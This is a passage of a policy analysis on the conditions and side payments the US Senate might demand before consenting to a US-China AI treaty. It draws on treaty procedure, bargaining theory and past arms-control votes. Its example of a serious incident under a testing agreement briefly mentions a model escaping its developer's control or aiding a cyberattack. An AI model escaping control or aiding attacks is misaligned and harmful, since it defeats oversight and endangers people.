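# Likely conditions and side payments for Senate consent to an AI treaty

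## How the Senate consents to a treaty, and what an AI treaty would contain

A treaty is a binding agreement between states. The US President negotiates treaties, but the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent before the President can make one. Few contested arms control treaties have won that two-thirds vote on their text alone. Senators attach conditions, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and presidents grant favours to win the last votes they need.

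In an AI treaty, the United States, China and perhaps other countries would accept limits or duties in developing advanced artificial intelligence. No President has sent one to the Senate. The Senate's procedure is documented, but any statement about what senators would demand is a projection from past bargains and from what senators say and propose now.

### From signature to deposit

Signing a treaty does not make the United States a party to it. The President must then send it to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee can report the treaty to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it can do nothing. A bill expires when a two-year Congress ends, but a treaty remains before the Senate until the Senate takes final action on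 it or agrees to return it to the President. If a Congress ends before the Senate has finished with a treaty the committee reported, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again. A President can therefore wait years for a friendlier Senate, and a hostile committee can block a treaty by taking no action.

On the floor, senators first consider the text of the treaty, which they can amend as they would a bill. They then turn to the resolution of ratification, the document they vote on. It states that the Senate advises and consents to ratification, and it needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. Once debate on the resolution begins, senators can no longer change the treaty's text, but they can attach provisions to the resolution. The Senate often agrees unanimously to skip the first stage, so most of the bargaining is over the resolution.

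Senators can amend a treaty's text or attach a provision by simple majority, but the final vote requires two thirds of those present and voting. If all 100 senators vote, 51 can add a condition, 67 are needed for consent, and 34 can block the treaty. Absences lower the number needed for consent, so 60 votes are enough if only 90 senators vote.

This gap gives opponents a second way to sink a treaty. Even if they lack the 34 votes to defeat it, they may find 51 for a killer condition, one that the President or the treaty partners cannot meet, so that consent has no effect. If 67 senators want the treaty, the opponents number at most 33 and need some of its supporters to pass such a condition. It passes when some supporters like it on its merits or do not want to explain at home why they opposed it. The pivotal senator, whose vote decides whether the treaty reaches two thirds, has the most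 to gain from asking for something in return. Opponents can also use long debate to delay the treaty. Sixty senators can vote to limit debate, after which the Senate must dispose of all pending provisions and hold the final vote within 30 more hours.

The Senate's vote of consent allows the President to ratify a treaty but does not require it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study for the Foreign Relations Committee, the President can then ratify the treaty, send it back to the Senate (perhaps with an added protocol), or refuse or fail to act. To ratify, the President signs an instrument of ratification and deposits it or, for a treaty between two countries, exchanges it for the other side's. Only then can the treaty bind the United States. The President cannot ratify without accepting the Senate's conditions, so a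 President who finds them intolerable has to leave the treaty unratified.

### Four kinds of condition

The Senate can attach several kinds of provisions to its consent to a treaty. A reservation exempts the United States from part of the treaty, or changes a U.S. obligation, without changing the text. An understanding records how the United States interprets a phrase. A declaration states a policy or an intention. A condition, in the narrow sense, requires the President to do something or specifies what must be true before the President may act. Senators also use "condition" for all of these provisions. This broader sense is more convenient because the Senate does not always choose its labels carefully, and a provision's effect matters, not its label. The examples in this table are invented.

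| Effect | Usual label | Invented AI example | What the partner must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds only the President | Condition (narrow sense) or declaration | Every March the President shall report to the Senate on each visit by foreign inspectors to an American data center. | Nothing |
| States an American reading of the treaty | Understanding | The United States understands "serious incident" to mean one that caused deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. | Nothing, unless it reads the phrase differently |
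| Requires a partner to act first | Condition (narrow sense), usually with a certification | The President shall not deposit the instrument of ratification before certifying that China has declared every data center with more than 10,000 AI chips. | Act before the treaty can take effect |
| Changes the text, or American duties under it | Amendment or reservation | The Senate strikes the clause that lets inspectors read training code. | Agree to the new terms |

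A certification is a formal statement by the President to Congress that a given fact is true. The table lists amendments and reservations in the same row because they have nearly the same effect in a two-party treaty. If the United States exempts itself from a duty that China bargained for, it is in effect making China a new offer, which China may decline.

A senator could address the same worry in any of these forms. Suppose she doubts that China will declare all its chips. She could ask for a yearly presidential report, or for an understanding that an undeclared data center is a serious breach. She could also insist on a certification before deposit, or on a tighter deadline in the treaty itself. A report requires nothing of China and gives her little assurance. A certification gives her far more, but it lets China decide whether the treaty ever starts, and it is a killer condition if no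 President could honestly make it. Much of the bargaining over an AI treaty would probably concern which form a demand takes, since senators and negotiators may agree on the worry but disagree on who should have to act.

A side payment, by contrast, is something of value offered outside the treaty to win a vote, such as federal money for a chip factory in a senator's state or a policy change unrelated to AI. The treaty partner has no say in it and may not care. Its weakness is that it depends on later decisions. Promised money needs an appropriation, which must also pass the House of Representatives, even though the House has no vote on treaties. Senators who distrust the promise can try to write it into the resolution as a condition binding the President to request the money, but Congress would still have to provide it.

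### Two example treaties

What senators would ask for depends on what the treaty requires, and proposals for AI treaties range from little more than a telephone line to a near-halt in development.

The testing agreement is the lighter one. It is hypothetical, though officials in Washington and Beijing have already discussed most of its parts. Each country would have its developers test advanced models before release according to shared standards, and each government would promptly notify the other of serious incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping in a major cyberattack. Each country would run the tests at home, with no foreign inspectors entering its data centers.

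The compute-limit agreement is much stricter, and a full draft exists in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. They write that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and they propose reaching it in stages. The draft has specific numbers and articles, so one can see what a senator would object to.

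The draft regulates AI by restricting compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centers. Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so Scher and colleagues instead limit the amount of calculation, which is easier to define and measure. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step.

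Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs advance approval and must accept monitoring. Runs below 10^22 need no approval. A separate rule bans further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that already existed when the agreement took effect. These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by the middle of that year. The draft would therefore stop companies from repeating training runs they had already completed, as well as slow the next generation of models.

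Enforcing a cap on computation depends on an accurate count of chips, so Article V covers hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level of computation, since it takes around a week to perform 10^22 operations. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would move its larger clusters to declared sites and submit a register of them, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving any AI chips would require 14 days' notice and approval.

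Inspectors could block even the training that remains legal. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to disclose all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. So an American company training a medium-sized model in Texas would need a Chinese official's signature. That requirement alone would probably draw more criticism in the Senate than the cap.

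An Executive Council sits at the top, with only two members at first, the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of a book that argues for a ban, has a council of 15 that decides most matters by majority, so other countries could outvote the United States. Senators who worry about sovereignty would surely prefer the veto. But they may dislike that the two-member version lets the technical body's director change the limits immediately for thirty days where delay would pose a security risk, and lets the council then make the change permanent. The Senate would be consenting to a cap that an American representative could later agree to tighten without returning to the Senate. A condition requiring the President to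 return first would be an obvious response.

### Why inspection touches company secrets

A missile factory can let an inspector count its missiles without giving one away. AI is harder to inspect safely because the thing worth stealing is information. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. The training code and data are nearly as sensitive because they would show a rival how to build a similar model.

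Inspectors cannot learn much from looking at a rack of chips, because the same chips can train a new model, which the treaty may forbid, or run an old one, which it allows. Scher and colleagues expect that, with current technology, inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to the chips to tell the two apart. For approved training runs, their draft also lets the technical body ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

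The draft's safeguards bar inspectors from carrying storage devices or data out of the building and provide for access logs and protection against copying. But the technical body would also share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments, so that each could check the other. The related draft with the 15-member council would instead keep such information inside the agency unless it found a violation. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan, along with the loss of America's lead in AI. Arms control partly addresses the risk of leaks through managed access, meaning inspection rules that let a site hide what inspectors do not need to see. How well this could work for AI is an open technical question, and the answer could affect many senators' votes.

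### Where diplomacy stands

Neither example is under negotiation as a treaty. As of early December 2026, the two governments have only a dialogue and a promised channel for warnings.

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry said a first session took place in September during the regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using its preferred term for AI. CBS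 News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts saw some value in the new working groups.

The plans that followed look like a rough outline of the testing agreement. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The same article, ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what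 would happen after an alert. A treaty would have to settle both questions.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and to keep AI under human control, but the account doesn't mention a military agreement (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Udinmwen, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. On the same trip Trump spoke against global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi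 Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue was held as a separate session, since neither Bessent's remarks after the trip nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentions one. The leaders expect to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of this needs the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service's 2001 study treats joint statements of this sort as non-binding and also describes executive agreements, which bind the United States without a two-thirds vote. A President who wanted only a testing agreement might well choose one of those routes, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest little interest in anything more formal. A compute-limit agreement would be much harder to conclude without the Senate, because it would restrict one of the country's largest industries for years, admit Chinese inspectors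 to American data centers, and need a commitment that outlasts the President who signed it.

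## The view that conditions and payments could win 67 votes

Some scholars of arms control think a President can win the two-thirds vote a treaty needs, but only by giving senators a lot in return. If they are right, a President who wanted an AI treaty would work out which senators decide the vote, find out what they want, and provide it through conditions or side payments. This view is based on bargaining theory and on what happened to earlier treaties.

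### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) pictures a head of government at two tables, with foreign negotiators at one and legislators, interest groups and advisers at the other. A country's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that the people at home would approve in a yes-or-no vote. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap, and a two-thirds rule almost certainly leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority would.

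A small win-set can help the President abroad. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, which gave him a good reason to refuse concessions. But the other side may doubt that the President can get the treaty ratified. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where the President means to keep a promise but the legislature refuses.

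Side payments can win the votes a treaty still lacks. Putnam would judge a payment by how much it raises the chance of ratification, not by its total value, so a payment to a senator who already planned to vote yes is wasted. Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators, and in 1978 the Senate approved each of the two Panama Canal treaties by 68 to 32, one vote more than necessary.

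Putnam also points out that legislators compare a deal with no deal, not with a better deal. A senator who believes the United States is comfortably ahead in AI will see little harm in having no treaty. A serious AI accident could change her mind without a side payment such as a chip factory.

Mayer (1992) argues in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations* that an agreement that benefits a country overall still harms some groups, and that those groups can often block it. A government can compensate them if it can link the deal to other issues. In one of his examples, a European official visited French prune growers and arranged benefits equal to what they would lose from trade concessions to the Americans. For an AI treaty, the groups to compensate would be the companies that train large models and the firms that sell them chips. Compensating them for a compute-limit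 agreement might cost more than Congress would pay. Few companies would need compensation for a testing agreement.

Mayer doubts that a small win-set always makes agreement harder. If everyone knows which terms the legislature will accept, negotiators have less to bargain over. Senators who announced their conditions early might therefore speed up the talks, provided China could accept them.

### The ratification premium

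Thirty years after Putnam's article, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz applied similar reasoning to arms control in *The Ratification Premium*. They start from the saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a politician with a tough reputation can make peace offers that would ruin one with a softer reputation. They argue that a dove can get the same kind of deal approved but has to pay more for it, and they call this extra cost the ratification premium.

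In their model, each politician weighs military strength against everything else the country could spend its resources on:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

The share of resources that the country gives to its military is m, the rival's share is f, and g measures how much the politician cares about the contest between them, so hawks have a high g. The first term is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of whatever the two are competing for, multiplied by g. Suppose both countries spend 25 percent. A politician with g = 1 would prefer to stay at 25 percent. One with g = 1.44 would prefer to spend 35 percent, and one with g = 0.64 would prefer 15 percent, even if the rival stays at 25.

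The politician who prefers 15 percent is a dove. As President, he would sign a treaty that cut American forces even if he knew that the rival would cheat. Unlike the President, the pivotal senator does not know whether the rival can be trusted, and she cannot learn this from a dove's signature. She can learn more from a hawk's signature, because a hawk would not agree to cuts that he thought unsafe.

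A dovish President therefore needs an endorser, a senator with a tough reputation who has the same information as the President. The endorser can ask for a payment in return. In the model, a paid endorsement can still persuade other senators because they can see the payment. An endorser asks for more when the rival is likely to cheat, so a modest payment is evidence that the treaty is safe.

Kreps and colleagues expect the payment to be extra military effort in areas the treaty does not cover. An endorser who took an unrelated favour would seem to have been bought, and could hardly vouch that the treaty was safe for national security. Carter's public works projects are consistent with this, since they went to wavering senators who only had to vote.

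The evidence for this view comes from two pairs of nuclear treaties. Nixon's 1972 treaty limiting missile defences passed 88–2, as did the accompanying agreement on missiles, and the weapons programmes he promised the military were ones he wanted anyway. Carter's follow-up, SALT II, met much more resistance. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues trusted on defence, wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. Carter announced about 4 percent in December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he gave up on the treaty. After the Cold War, George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty passed without a dissenting vote. Barack Obama's New START treaty passed 71–26 in 2010, only after he promised tens of billions of dollars for nuclear modernisation.

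Two pairs of treaties make a small sample, and SALT II never came to a vote, so nobody can know whether meeting Nunn's demands would have won the Senate's consent. A bigger difficulty is that an AI treaty, like a trade agreement, would redistribute a lot of money. Kreps and colleagues themselves note that few interest groups take part in arms control debates. When an agreement redistributes a lot of money, lobbies inform Congress directly, more people expect payment, and the President loses some of the advantage of knowing more than the legislators.

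The model suggests that Trump could get an AI treaty through with smaller side payments than a Democrat could, since his dislike of global rules would reassure Republicans that he had not been fooled. But it also allows for a President so hawkish that he rejects even the smallest limits the other side would accept, which leaves the Senate with no treaty to vote on. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen put him closer to that type. A Democrat who won in 2028 after promising to slow AI down would be a dove in the model and would probably need the endorsement of a Republican who sees the intelligence on China. Kreps and colleagues expect the premium to rise as the parties move apart, which gives a dovish President a reason to choose an executive agreement instead of a treaty.

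### The chemical weapons bargain of 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The United States signed it in January 1993, but the Senate did not approve it until more than four years later. Senate leaders had scheduled a vote for September 1996. The Clinton administration asked them to withdraw the treaty hours beforehand, as Senator Jesse Helms later complained in the Congressional Record.

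Helms, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the convention. In January 1997 he wrote to Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, that other Republican priorities should come first. *Helms to Delay Vote On Chemical Arms Pact* (Lippman, 1997) reports that Helms's agenda included reforming the United Nations and reorganising the State Department. He had long wanted to fold smaller foreign affairs agencies, including the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, into the department. On 18 April, six days before the Senate voted on the convention, the administration announced a plan to do so.

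The evidence that this was a side payment is circumstantial. Government Executive's *Foreign Affairs Shuffle Advances* (1997) reported that many saw the plan as the administration's attempt to win Helms's support by meeting his demands. In a transcript published by the Federation of American Scientists, Clinton denied any linkage and said he did not expect Helms to vote for the convention. Helms voted against it, so if the plan won anything from him, it was his cooperation as a chairman who could have kept the treaty in his committee. He let the treaty out before he had everything he wanted, since Clinton signed the reorganisation into law only in October 1998, according to the Jesse Helms Center's *Senator Helms and the State Department*.

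The rest of the bargain was in the resolution of ratification, which reached the floor with 33 conditions. Supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 of them, covering subjects from the treatment of inspectors to export controls. Supporters regarded the other five as killer conditions. One would have delayed deposit of the instrument of ratification until Russia had ratified. Supporters had to win a floor vote to remove each of the five, and because Democrats held only 45 seats, they needed Republican votes each time. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* nevertheless describes the removals as agreed by both sides. One senator argued in the Congressional Record that the convention's benefits for American intelligence would be lost unless the Senate struck a disputed condition.

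On 24 April the Senate consented by 74 votes to 26, with all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans in favour. The next day Clinton made the certifications that the resolution required before deposit, and the United States joined four days before the convention took effect. A President could therefore meet the 28 conditions almost at once, although the Arms Control Association warned that some of them, such as withholding dues, could eventually deprive the country of its vote in the treaty's governing body.

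It is impossible to say how many of the 29 Republicans the conditions won over, because there were many other reasons to vote yes. The chemical industry supported the convention. Bob Dole, whose doubts had helped stop it in 1996 when he was running for President, endorsed it the day before the vote. Lott supported it after Clinton sent him a letter about the circumstances in which the United States would withdraw. The convention was also about to take effect with or without the United States, which gave senators a stronger reason to vote yes. An AI treaty between the United States and one other country would have no such deadline, since it could not take effect without the United States.

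### A refrigerant treaty with a clause about China

The Kigali Amendment shows that a similar bargain was still possible in 2022. It adds hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Countries agree to phase down production and use of these gases, and those that the protocol classes as developing, including China, get more time. The Senate consented on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour.

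A separate provision addressed possible objections to China's easier schedule. Republican Senators Dan Sullivan of Alaska and Mike Lee of Utah proposed declaring that China is not a developing country and requiring the Secretary of State to propose removing it from the protocol's list of such countries. The Senate adopted this 96–0. The provision only required the United States to propose the change, so it could not stop the treaty, and China kept its status. Senators could tell voters that they had stood up to China, and President Biden could still ratify. An AI treaty would probably attract similar provisions, and a President should welcome them.

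Kigali was an easier case than AI in almost every other way. American manufacturers had already developed substitutes for the gases and wanted to sell them, and the amendment will eventually restrict trade with countries that stay out. Congress had passed a law in 2020 requiring a similar phase-down, so senators were consenting to limits that already applied at home. Without comparable American legislation on AI, senators voting on a treaty would also have to settle whether to accept such limits at home.

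### Counting to 67

Democrats gained nine seats in the November 2026 elections, and their caucus will hold 56 of the 100 seats from January 2027 (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). That figure includes two independents, Angus King and Bernie Sanders. If all 100 senators vote and the whole caucus supports a treaty, the treaty will also need votes from 11 of the 44 Republicans. Each Democrat who votes against it raises that number by one.

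Eleven Republicans is a quarter of their caucus. The table takes the share of voting Republicans who supported each of four earlier treaties and applies it to the new Senate. The Senate voted on all four treaties under Democratic presidents.

| Treaty and year of vote | Republicans in favour | Same share of 44 | Total with all 56 in the Democratic caucus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 53% | 23 | 79 |
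| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 44% | 19 | 75 |
| New START, 2010 | 32% | 14 | 70 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 (rejected) | 7% | 3 | 59 |

If Republicans supported an AI treaty at the rate they supported New START, it would pass, but it could lose only three Democrats. At the test ban rate, it would fall eight votes short even if every Democrat voted for it. The table applies past rates and does not forecast how Republicans would vote on AI.

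The gain in seats also overstates the gain in votes for a treaty. The Democratic caucus had 47 members before the election and needed 20 Republicans, and now it needs 11. But a flipped seat adds a vote only if the departing Republican would have voted no. Susan Collins of Maine, who lost her seat, supported New START and might well have supported an AI treaty. She was also the only Republican senator from a state that Kamala Harris carried in 2024 (Stanton and Bickerton 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). All 44 Republicans in the new Senate will represent states that Trump won, so the 11 would have to come from states where cooperation with China is probably harder to sell to voters.

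Democratic votes are not guaranteed either. Eight of the party's nine gains came in states that Trump carried, according to Inquisitr's *Mary Peltola beats Dan Sullivan as Democrats clinch 56-44 Senate majority* (2026). A new senator from Texas or Ohio might worry about losing data center investment, or about a challenger accusing her of letting in Chinese inspectors. If Democrats like her wavered, the President would have to offer side payments to senators in both parties. Among Republicans, the most likely targets would be those who already distrust the AI companies, and members of the Armed Services and Intelligence committees whose judgement on China others follow.

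Democrats will run the Foreign Relations Committee, so a Republican chairman could not hold up a treaty as Helms did. Democrats could also strike a killer condition without Republican votes if no more than five of them defected. But that condition might be the reason some of the 11 were willing to vote yes, so striking it could leave the treaty short of 67 votes.

This view assumes that a President sends the Senate a treaty, and until January 2029 only Trump can. If he did and 40 Republicans voted for it, he would need 27 votes from the Democratic caucus. The pivotal senator would then be a Democrat, who might ask for worker protections or stronger rules on the companies instead of tougher terms for China.

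### What senators and companies have said

The best evidence of Democratic interest is a letter that 17 Democratic senators sent Trump on 23 September 2026, just before his Washington summit with Xi. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, describes the letter as a call for a formal agreement. The senators asked for talks on standards for developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems, and technological verification of whatever the two sides agree. This is close to the testing agreement with some verification added. They did not mention foreign inspectors or a limit on compute. Signing carried little political risk, because they were asking Trump to do something he already planned to do. Thirty members of the caucus did not sign, but that does not mean they were opposed.

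Sanders went further in September, when he urged Trump to negotiate a comprehensive AI treaty with China and compared it to the nuclear agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reported. His vote would be among the first a President could count on, so his support is little evidence of whether a treaty could win 67 votes.

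Company leaders' support for a slower pace is newer and perhaps more useful. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to pace automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). If the companies supported a treaty, senators from technology states could vote for it at less political risk, much as industry support helped the treaties on refrigerants and chemical weapons.

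But the companies have not endorsed a treaty that would put inspectors in their data centers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed American legislation with outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause, and the compute-limit agreement would go well beyond one because its cap is below existing models. Company support could even lose Republican votes. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit.

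Some Republicans are concerned about AI, but so far they have responded with domestic bills. In 2025 Josh Hawley of Missouri joined Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in proposing that developers submit advanced models to federal testing. That year Hawley also introduced a bill to cut off AI trade and research cooperation with China. That record would make him a credible endorser in the sense of Kreps and colleagues, because nobody would suspect him of being soft on China. He would also be hard to win over, and would probably insist on terms that China would have to accept.

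## The views that only strict terms are worth having, or that no terms would work

In bargaining theory, conditions are concessions the President makes to win votes. Many conservative senators and analysts instead see strict conditions as the test of whether a treaty is worth having, because a weak one would bind the United States while China cheated. Others think no terms could satisfy both the Senate and Beijing, so a President who wants an agreement should avoid the two-thirds vote. Both views come mostly from debates over other treaties, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation.

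### Opposing any limit, or only an unverified one

Politicians who speak against AI limits have different objections. Better inspections might persuade someone who doubts that China would comply, but they would not persuade someone who thinks the United States should accept no limit.

Trump has objected to limiting AI at all. In September he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" for AI, and he compared warnings about the technology to climate change and other supposed hoaxes, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He explained his refusal to work with China by saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Verification can't resolve that objection, and stricter inspections would strengthen it because they would open American companies up further.

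Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave a different reason. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported him saying that AI companies could regulate themselves and that the country could not have a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". Taken literally, this is an argument against the United States stopping alone. If both countries stopped and could check on each other, the United States might keep its lead. Johnson may well oppose that too, and he has no vote on treaties, but a senator who uses his argument could still support a verified treaty.

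Senators' remarks are harder to sort. At a hearing in June, lawmakers from both parties wanted to keep the American lead in AI (Quaggin 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). In July Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, asked for tighter export controls and for American technology to become the global standard (IANS, *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*). Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised the September summit for stabilising relations but insisted that the United States must continue to lead. All three positions are compatible with the testing agreement, which would not stop anyone from building a better model, but they are hard to reconcile with the compute-limit agreement.

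Some Democrats distrust Beijing too. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) quoted Ron Wyden of Oregon accusing China of "breaking nearly every trade promise it has made". Wyden said China was withholding rare-earth minerals and failing to buy the farm goods it had promised to. He was talking about trade, but a senator who believes this would probably want to know how the United States would detect and punish a breach of an AI treaty.

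No public count shows how many senators hold each objection. If all 100 senators voted and the whole Democratic caucus supported a treaty, its verification terms could still affect the outcome unless at least 34 of the 44 Republicans would reject any limit on AI.

### Strict terms as the test of a treaty

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996 for reasons that carry over easily to AI. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Spring (1996) argued that the United States would give up its weapons while outlaw states kept theirs and gained a military advantage. Spring warned that American intelligence might not notice, and quoted James Woolsey, the former Director of Central Intelligence, who had told the Foreign Relations Committee that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones. Even if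 the United States caught a violator, punishment would go through the UN Security Council, where China and Russia could veto it. More than 7,700 American production facilities might also have to file reports and admit inspectors, at a direct cost of up to $200 million a year.

A senator could make almost the same speech about the compute-limit agreement. American companies would have to obey the cap because American courts would enforce it. China might hide a data center, and it could use its veto on the treaty's Executive Council to block any decision against itself.

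The Senate put some of this thinking into its 1997 resolution of ratification for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Condition 10, printed in full in the Congressional Record for 23 April, declares that the convention serves American interests only if all parties comply strictly, "measured by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply". It also notes that the intelligence agencies had low confidence in their ability to monitor compliance. But the administration could accept the condition, one of the 28 agreed, because it required only annual reports and briefings at least four times a year.

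Other senators wanted more than reports. Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, supported the convention with all 33 conditions. He wanted Russia to ratify, countries such as Libya and North Korea to take part, and the United States to have high confidence that it could detect significant violations. He said he would reconsider his support if the Senate struck the disputed conditions. The Senate struck them anyway and approved the convention with seven votes to spare.

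In the same day's debate, under a procedure settled in advance, the Senate rejected the version with all 33 conditions by voice vote and then immediately took it up again so that supporters could try to remove the five they disliked. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who was arguing against the convention, asked for the Record to show that he had voted for the strict version. He said many of his colleagues had done the same to show that they favoured the convention if it had certain protections. They may have been sincere, but their votes are poor evidence of what they would have done if Clinton had accepted their terms, because they knew the vote on the strict version would not be final.

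A related objection concerns sovereignty, and better verification does not fully answer it. *Key Treaties That Threaten American Sovereignty* (Groves 2021), also published by Heritage, opposes treaties that would subject American law to international rules or restrict the country's freedom of action. Groves treats a lack of broad bipartisan support for a treaty as a sign that the public does not back it. He advises Presidents to consult senators before and during negotiations, and not to sign agreements that are unlikely to win consent.

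The 1997 resolution shows how senators might turn this concern into conditions. Condition 6 requires the President to submit any amendment to the convention to the Senate as a new treaty, and senators could apply the same rule to any tightening of an AI treaty's cap. In Condition 17, the Senate urges American negotiators to reject clauses that would stop it from attaching reservations.

The best reply to the strict-terms view is that senators should compare an imperfectly verified treaty with no treaty. Without a treaty, China may openly train any model it likes. With one, it would have to cheat in secret, which would probably be slower and more expensive. Insisting that the other side move first can also be a mistake. Grams doubted that Russia would ratify the chemical convention if the United States went first, but Russia ratified it in November 1997, about six months after the United States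 joined. His warning about reports that Russia had designed new chemical weapons to evade the treaty was better founded. In 2018 Britain blamed Russia for an attack in Salisbury with a type of nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union.

Russian cheating did not make the convention a bad deal for the United States, because the country had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons. Kyl himself said it would do so with or without the treaty. The United States has made no such decision about large AI models, so a compute limit that China evaded could do it great harm. The strict-terms view is therefore stronger against the compute-limit agreement than it was against the chemical convention. It is much weaker against the testing agreement. If China secretly skipped its tests, the United States would lose some reassurance, but American companies' models would still be safer because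 of the companies' own tests.

The sovereignty objection also has a partial answer. A treaty that won 67 votes would have the broad support Groves asks for, and in a two-member council the United States could veto any tightening of the cap. Neither point would satisfy a senator who objects on principle to Chinese inspectors in Texas.

### The view that no package would work

Those who think no package would work believe, in Putnam's terms, that the American and Chinese win-sets do not overlap. In their view, any conditions that won over enough Republicans to reach 67 votes would be unacceptable to Beijing. They can point to the Senate's record on treaties, its recent failure to agree on an AI bill, and statements by Trump and the Chinese government.

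The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear test explosions, in October 1999, with only 48 senators voting for it and 51 against. In December 2012 the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities failed 61 to 38, five votes short of two thirds of those voting, even though the resolution already contained reservations to protect American law. Bob Dole, the former Republican leader, worked the Senate floor in his wheelchair, but only eight Republicans voted yes, according to Roll Call's *Treaty Semantics, Senate Politics and the Paris Climate Talks* (2015). If a treaty that did not involve foreign inspectors or a military rival could fail, an AI treaty with China would seem to have poor prospects.

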